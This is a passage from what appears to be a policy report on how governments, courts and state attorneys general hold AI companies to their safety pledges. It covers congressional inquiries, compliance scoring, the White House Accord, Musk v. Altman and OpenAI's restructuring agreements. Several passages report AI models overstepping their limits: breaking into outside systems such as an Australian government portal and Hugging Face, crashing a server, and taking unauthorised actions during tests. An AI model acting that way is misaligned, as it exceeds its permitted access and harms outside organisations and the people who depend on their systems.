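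OpenAI wrote in its email that its model had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. The company sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials did not hear of it until nine days after it was sent. The government was therefore responsible for part of the overall delay, although a direct call to a senior official would probably have shortened it. The timeline does not show whether OpenAI needed four weeks to work out what it put in the email.

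### Which answers outsiders could check

| Inquiry | Deadline | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US senators to OpenAI, July 2024 (12 questions) | 13 August 2024 | Kwon said the 20 percent pledge stood and most non-disparagement terms would go unenforced | Written promises, but no figure for compute |
| UK parliamentary question on Google, July 2025 | None stated | The minister expected signatories to keep their agreements | No assessment of Google's compliance |
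| 60 UK parliamentarians to Google, August 2025 (three requests) | None stated | Google said it was fulfilling its commitments | Google disclosed that AISI got the model after release |
| Casar and colleagues to OpenAI, August 2026 | New deadline of 15 September after the first reply | OpenAI referred mostly to published reports | Casar listed nine unanswered matters |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, September 2026 (seven questions) | 24 September 2026 | Unclear | None known |
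| Hawley to OpenAI, September 2026 (16 questions) | 1 October 2026 | A press statement; no fuller reply appears to be public | A hearing without agreed next steps |
| Australian hearing, October 2026 | Answers given in person | Kwon apologised and promised faster notice | The government later released emails that confirmed key dates |

Most of the answers that outsiders could check involved a second party with its own records. Services Australia had the email and its arrival time. AISI knew when it had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google would have taken a real risk by giving TIME a false date. The US AI Safety Institute could confirm or deny that it had an agreement with OpenAI.

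Legislators had to take a company's word or go without an answer when the company held all the evidence. This applied to Google's statement that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before release, and to questions about how many times OpenAI's models have exceeded their limits and how those models are classified under its framework. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. The committee could not independently confirm this, and Kwon had just conceded that an agency might not notice such a breach on its own.

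Compute is the clearest case, because legislators asked about it in 2024 and Kwon discussed it again in 2026. He told the Australian committee that the share of OpenAI's total compute devoted to alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage", which is more specific than anything in his reply to the senators. The increase implies that the share had been lower before, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the 2023 pledge, because alignment is narrower than safety research as a whole and the pledge concerned only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kwon did not tell either legislature how much compute that was or how much of it the company had since spent on safety.

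## Why governments that brokered the pledges rarely punished shortfalls

Legislators mostly had to ask companies whether they had kept their promises. The governments that obtained those promises were better placed, because they had agreed the wording and set up institutes to test models. Yet by early December 2026 the US, UK and South Korean governments do not appear to have fined any signatory or taken one to court for breaking the White House commitments or the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or to have formally declared a breach. Clark, the British minister, probably came closest when she said, in her reply about Gemini 2.5 Pro, that she expected signatories to stand by their agreements.

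The apparent lack of government action over shortfalls is more certain for the US and UK, where reporters and campaigners have followed the pledges closely, than for South Korea. Officials may also have complained to companies in private. The federal inquiries that opened in 2026 concern consumer protection and AI agents that broke into outside systems, not the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

### How far companies kept the pledges

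One possible reason governments rarely acted is that there was little to punish. The most detailed evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company earned a point if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

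The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The table shows how the results varied by commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 |
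| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Protecting model weights | 23% or 17% | 1 or 0 |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. Its table gives Palantir full marks, but its text lists the company among eleven with zero. That one score accounts for the whole difference, and the average is poor either way.

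The scores are too generous in some places and too harsh in others. Many companies got full credit for marking AI-generated content because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A zero can mean that a company kept its work secret, not that it did nothing, because only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also left out leaks and press reports, so OpenAI's top score doesn't reflect the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o's tests.

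The scores don't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

A simpler test for the Seoul pledges is whether each signatory published its safety framework, due by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a November 2025 preprint, reports that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not published one, apparently including all three Chinese companies. This count doesn't measure the quality of the other twelve frameworks, but it also doesn't depend on how generously one reads the text. Governments therefore had clear, visible breaches to respond to.

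### Why officials held back

The pledges gave officials no penalty to impose and made nobody responsible for checking whether companies complied. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The lack of penalties is enough to explain why no company was fined, but not why officials said so little, since a minister doesn't need an enforcement clause to name the companies that missed a deadline.

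Vague wording also made accusations risky. Wang and colleagues say that ambiguity in the commitments was a core source of their initial disagreements, which affected nearly a quarter of the scores. A government that accused a company of failing to empower its safety staff would have faced the same problem. In September 2023, the White House tightened one phrase by defining the models in scope by comparison with each company's own best model instead of the industry's. It is less clear whether this bound the first seven signatories. Vague wording can excuse arguable conduct, such as Google's late publication of its model card, but not a failure to publish any framework at all.

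Governments' need for access to models may matter more. Government testers can usually examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and an institute that accuses a company of breaking a pledge risks losing that cooperation. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

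In August 2026, the US government still relied on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that a new framework let developers give officials certain models for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether a company had ignored it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

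No official has said publicly that a government stayed quiet for fear of losing access, and AISI has been willing to embarrass developers. Nolan reported that AISI had disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. However, AISI had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. A company can probably tolerate that kind of finding more easily than a government's statement that the company broke a promise.

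Governments' desire for investment and fear of losing a technological race are harder to document as reasons for inaction, although their priorities have plainly changed. MeriTalk contrasts the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which focused heavily on safety, with the later New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", a position close to the Trump administration's. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders have asked for it. An administration that wants companies to police themselves has little reason to publicize their failures. These motives are plausible for the UK and South Korea too, but there seems to be no public evidence that an official in either country declined to act because of them.

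All three governments also changed hands within about a year of the Seoul summit: Britain's in July 2024, the US's in January 2025 and South Korea's in June 2025. The new leaders inherited promises they hadn't negotiated. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place, and his officials later sought a new agreement instead of enforcing the old one. Turnover can't fully explain the lack of punishment, though. The Washington Post reported the rushed GPT-4o tests six months before Biden left office, and the public questions to OpenAI about its pledges came from senators.

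The Biden administration may have seen little point in policing the pledges because it expected to replace them. When it announced them, it also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a preprint on British AI policy, notes that the Seoul pledges drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Officials trying to spread such frameworks to more companies may prefer encouragement to blame.

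This reasoning became weaker as the laws failed to pass. The pledges were meant to be temporary, but they outlasted the administration that designed them. In June 2026, nearly three years after the first pledges, Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* was still comparing proposals for federal rules, including a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and a blueprint from OpenAI.

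Governments imposed no sanctions because the pledges carried no penalties. Political priorities and dependence on companies for access best explain why governments also stayed silent about shortfalls, particularly since 2025, though the evidence for both explanations is circumstantial.

### A broken pledge as deception

The US government did have one legal tool that needed no enforcement clause. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC can treat a company's broken promise as deceptive. The agency compares what a company tells its users with what its software, rules and staff actually do, according to Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does*. For example, the FTC alleged that MoviePass, a cinema subscription service that advertised a film a day, had invalidated the passwords of 75,000 heavy users on the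 pretext of suspicious activity.

Under this theory, it doesn't matter that an AI company's pledge was voluntary, just as no statute obliged MoviePass to offer a film a day. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every major model before release, and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the statement was false and misled people in a way that mattered to them.

That last step is difficult for the joint pledges because companies made them to governments. A chatbot subscriber may never have heard of the White House commitments, let alone relied on them. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the promise in its advertising or on a product page. The promise would also need to be specific enough to be false, and as Helen Toner told senators, a company can accurately claim extensive testing whether it does a great deal or very little. A promise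 about the future raises another problem, since a company can sincerely mean it and later change its mind.

Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. National Law Review's *Recent Developments Signal Shift In FTC Enforcement Strategy, Not Enforcement Priorities* (2026) describes a case against Greenway, a car dealer accused of charging more than its advertised prices. Greenway paid no penalty, because the FTC Act allows the agency to seek an order but not damages. It had to stop the practice and file compliance reports, and it faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if it disobeys the order. The FTC has won far larger sums from some digital businesses, but it also enforces other consumer laws and rules that may not apply to a safety pledge. Still, such an order could be valuable because it would bind a company to a promise it could otherwise rewrite.

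The agency's leadership has been reluctant to go that far. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the law on unfair practices requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. By the end of 2025 he chaired the FTC, and the agency had cancelled the order. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes him as sceptical of applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone has shown harm. Most alleged breaches of safety pledges, such as a late report or a shortened test, come before any harm. But a deception case would rest on the company's own false statement, so Ferguson's argument about Rytr wouldn't rule it out.

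The FTC has also applied the theory to companies that follow state AI laws. Its proposed policy statement warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, doubts that it would act against the president's wishes. Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, a repost of an article on a television interview, quotes her as saying that the current chair has made clear that Trump alone decides what the agency does. Khan is a critic of the administration, but if Trump himself signed a safety pledge, it would be a good test of her claim.

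### The White House Accord

Trump signed such a pledge on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to four steps, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

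1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the teams, receive the auditors' reports and see that problems are fixed.

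The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the new pledge, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The new pledge leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection, which were among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments.

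Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The companies' own boards are responsible for day-to-day oversight. The government's role is less clear. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Ferguson among its senior members. El Cronista noted that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. The Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force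 starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, but it is unclear what it would do to a company that failed to report an incident.

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some respects. Those commitments included testing by outside experts, but they did not include an outside check on whether a company's safeguards work or make a board committee responsible for fixing failures. The first step also covers models during training, when outsiders see the least.

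Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single way of testing, so companies still choose their own auditors and methods. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The Accord is more specific about who should check what, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same four steps as OpenAI. It does worst on public verification, because auditors report to the board and none of the four steps requires a company to publish their findings. The 2023 commitments at least included public reports, so journalists and watchdogs could notice when one was missing.

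AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the Accord's commitments were not new because every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. That may be too dismissive, since a company can have an outside evaluator without letting it check all the controls. The newsletter also complained that the Accord set no deadlines, which was fair at the time, but the companies have since added some. After the companies met US officials in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that they had promised to set up the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. The White House said the companies wanted the independent compliance committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

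Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like these. The Accord could make a deception case easier to prove, because an auditor's report might show which control failed and when the board learned of it. The FTC can legally demand such documents in an investigation, but it would first need a reason to open one, and the four steps don't require a committee that finds a shortfall to make it public.

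## Lawsuits and state oversight over OpenAI's founding mission

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit, which made it subject to charity law regardless of any pledge to a government. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later started a competitor, relied on that law when he sued the company in 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also relied on it to negotiate conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

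### When a mission becomes enforceable

California law requires three things for a charitable trust: a donor who shows an intention to create one, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. A public mission statement alone isn't enough. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied this test to OpenAI in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026).

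A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes. Musk said he had given it on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source, meaning anyone could use and study its technology. The judge left that dispute for trial, but she rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor's condition must go beyond what the charity already does. A research hospital, for example, can hold a trust for medical research.

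Neither of Musk's conditions concerned safety. If he had won, the court would have enforced a promise about OpenAI's structure, which affects safety only indirectly, by determining who makes the decisions and what they stand to gain.

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", but excluded the general public to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the university had failed to fill with a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that case when she ruled that Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, could sue as a donor.

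OpenAI objected that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. Another charity owns these accounts, and the donor can only recommend grants from them. The judge thought accepting this argument would prevent donors from enforcing many charitable trusts.

Most people cannot sue to enforce OpenAI's mission, even though it is meant to benefit everyone. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's Charter names nobody to enforce its duty to humanity, and the attorney general's role partly fills that gap.

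A donor also has to sue in time. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. The periods began when he knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, that he had grounds to sue.

Musk asked the court to send money back to the nonprofit, remove OpenAI's leaders and unwind its corporate structure. Soon after he first sued, the consumer group Public Citizen went further in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, the letter argued that if OpenAI no longer served its public purpose, California law required it to dissolve and transfer the value of its assets to other charities.

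### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then sued again in federal court in Oakland that August, in *Musk v. Altman*, case 4:24-cv-04722. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. By January 2026, four claims against Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI remained in the first phase: breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let all four go to trial. She dismissed two of the three remaining claims against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, and kept the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of duty.

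OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit "baseless and a part of his ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Three days before jury selection, the judge granted Musk's request to drop the fraud claims, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk therefore no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had knowingly lied to him, and only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims against them went to trial.

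Musk also changed the remedy he sought. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a court filing that in January he had asked only for more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, payable to himself. By the trial he wanted the money to go to the nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) put the sum at more than $130 billion, and other outlets reported $150 billion. OpenAI complained that he was adding "extravagant new remedies" on the eve of trial, but the change made the case look more like a defence of a charity and less like a competitor's claim.

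The documents gave Musk some good evidence about the founders' promises. In September 2017 he told them by email that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances, but in November he wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk.

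These notes show that Brockman doubted his own assurances, but they don't show that the founders had already decided to convert. OpenAI formed its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than a year later. It then moved all its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

OpenAI replied that Musk had donated without a promise that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had also wanted a for-profit company. In 2017 and 2018 he discussed creating one and negotiated for a majority stake that would give him "unilateral control", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026). He also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's lawyers said he sued only after founding xAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and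 sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and one said it had generated value for the nonprofit.

The dispute over timing depended on many of the same events. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though he later asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

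Musk argued that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, by his account, the limits on investors' profits disappeared. In 2019 Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", although they could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share of the rest. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. Both sides therefore had serious arguments about what Musk should have known.

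### What the trial revealed about safety

The most useful safety evidence concerned who had authority over OpenAI's models. Zico Kolter, a nonprofit director who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model's release "two times". He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony from the trial transcript.

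Kolter's account gives outsiders evidence they had lacked that the committee could slow a release. But he did not name the models in the passages quoted, and the public record doesn't show what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. His description would fit either a delay of a few days to finish paperwork or one that forced OpenAI to fix a dangerous model.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the business, added to critics' concerns when a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A nonprofit committee could still review the company's safety work, but Taylor's answer suggests that it has to rely heavily on staff of the business it oversees.

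Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also testified about the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The firing was in principle the nonprofit's strongest use of its power, but Altman returned within days. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), law professors Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests won. That is a fair reading of who controls the company, but it doesn't settle whether the directors removed Altman to protect safety, since they cited a loss of confidence in his candour.

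### A verdict about timing

In the first stage of the trial, an advisory jury of nine heard evidence on whether the defendants were liable. The judge could have rejected its verdict, and she was to decide on remedies herself in the second stage.

The jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May 2026. Meanwhile, Gonzalez Rogers started the remedies stage, and Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, began explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. About an hour into his testimony, the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had reached a verdict.

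The jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form, unanimously finding that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were counted back from his federal filing, so he needed grounds that arose after August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

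No one ruled on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. The jury also didn't consider OpenAI's separate defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a competitor. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* wrote that jurors found OpenAI "not liable" for breaching the trust. That correctly describes the outcome, but readers could take it to mean that the jury had cleared the company.

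Both sides also overstated the result. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not ruled on Musk's motives. Savitt's claim that the decision was substantive was better supported, because jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew. Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which no court had found.

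Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge thought he might struggle because the timing of his claims was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to focus on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have understood that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won the appeal, it would therefore probably lead to further proceedings, not directly to a ruling on the mission.

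It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. As of late July, International Business Times reported only that he had promised to. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the appeal that reached the Ninth Circuit that month was xAI's, in an unrelated trade-secret dispute.

### The 2025 restructuring review

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more lasting influence over OpenAI. The company had planned to free its for-profit business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan broke. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's Rob Bonta. In 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI proposed to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with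 a stated public mission.

On 5 September 2025, while still reviewing the new plan, Bonta and Jennings warned OpenAI's board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, calling the deaths "unacceptable". They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The officials were treating the safety of a consumer product as part of OpenAI's duty as a charity. No court has tested this argument, but OpenAI had a strong reason to take it seriously because it needed both officials not to oppose the restructuring.

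Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 paragraphs. These are the main terms on safety and control:

- On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can stop a release even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds.
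- The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but can attend all of its meetings.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors and can remove them. Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The business will publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff will be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
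- The nonprofit will give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the business's mission.

Delaware obtained similar commitments and announced that the business would use the principles in the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission. The California agreement requires the business to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as setting out those principles. This gives the Charter more weight than an ordinary web page has, but neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement mentions the Charter's pledge to stop competing or sets out when OpenAI would have to act on it.

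The California terms are easier to enforce than the White House commitments or the Seoul pledges because a San Francisco court can resolve disputes and neither party can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum sets no fine, and several terms leave OpenAI room to interpret them. The business's board decides which of its directors count as independent. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The 21 days' notice gives Bonta time to object in court, but he has no automatic veto.

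The mission-only rule applies to directors and members of the safety committee, but employees make many of the decisions that matter most. During the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its evaluations three days later. It isn't public whether the safety committee knew about any of this at the time. To prove a breach, an attorney general would probably have to show that directors made or approved a safety decision for financial reasons.

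### Critics and officials

Critics attacked the agreements as soon as they appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered, and OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for details. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays later weakened Weissman's argument, though it didn't show that the nonprofit had overruled the business on anything important.

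The most detailed criticism came from EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, which wrote to Bonta during the Musk trial. It asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether its board was independent enough. It cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it said raised doubts about who had chosen the directors. One coalition member alleged that OpenAI might have withheld important facts from Bonta. This matters legally because Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material, but the coalition didn't identify any such fact in its public statement.

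Bonta and Jennings defended the outcome as an improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. Jennings said that after "a long and intensive negotiation" OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that the concessions he had secured would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that safety came first. He also counted OpenAI's commitment to stay in California as a gain. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and over $1 billion in annual economic impact that OpenAI brings to the state. Bonta therefore had reasons unrelated to the mission to reach a deal, but this doesn't show that he accepted weaker safety terms because of them.

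The officials are right that OpenAI's original plan was worse for the nonprofit, which would have lost control. The critics have the better argument about whether outsiders can tell if the terms work. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments against public information. It rated five as compliant, eight as "presumed compliant" (usually because it had found no sign of a breach), one as partly compliant and one as uncertain. Two were not yet due. It rated the other three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the resources OpenAI must give the nonprofit, and the independence of the business's directors.

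Those ratings come from advocates who opposed the restructuring, including lawyers from Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed during the Musk case. But the advocates gave OpenAI credit for keeping its headquarters, mission and Charter in place, and they treated missing evidence as grounds for questions, not proof of a breach. Their concern about staffing is also hard to dismiss, because the safety committee consists of part-time board members and they found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the business.

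The second nonprofit-only director was due by late October 2026, and the business's first annual report at about the same time. It is unclear whether OpenAI met either deadline.

### What each route obtained

| | Musk's lawsuit | The attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Right to act | A donor's interest in how the charity used his gifts | Legal responsibility for protecting charitable assets |
| Ruling on the mission | None | None, because they settled without a court case |
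| Control of OpenAI | No change | The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove directors |
| Safety | No conditions | Mission-only decisions by directors, and a committee that can stop releases |
| Money | No award | A review of the nonprofit's stake, about 26 percent of the business |
| Public information | Emails, private notes and sworn testimony | The agreed terms, but little about how OpenAI applies them |
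| Continuing power | A possible appeal | Notice, regular meetings and the right to sue |

The attorneys general obtained much more than Musk did because of their timing and their legal powers. They negotiated while OpenAI still needed them not to block its restructuring, whereas Musk asked a court to reverse changes that had begun years earlier. The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, although critics dispute whether that was enough.

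Musk's suit brought out more information than the state agreements did. Without it, the public would probably not have seen Brockman's notes or heard Kolter describe the safety committee's work under oath. The state agreements produced no comparable account of how the committee uses its powers. Murray and Andhov take the verdict as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Few donors could have afforded the case, and Musk's rivalry with OpenAI gave OpenAI's lawyers an easy way to question his motives.

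The finding about when Musk should have known of OpenAI's changes doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to his case. Bonta also reserved all his rights in the memorandum, so the agreement did not prevent him from suing OpenAI in November 2026. If either official concluded that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, a court could still have to decide whether it had, which the jury never did.

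## Consumer-protection cases over chatbot safety claims

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI over safety because it had begun as a charity. Consumer-protection law applies to any company with customers. An attorney general needs only evidence that the company misled the public about what it was selling, even if there is no donor, charitable trust or pledge to a government. By early December 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under such laws, and the FTC was investigating several AI developers. No court appears to have decided whether any of the disputed safety claims were deceptive.

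### How a safety claim becomes a deceptive practice

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state supreme court's definition of a deceptive act as a "representation, omission, or practice" that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment.

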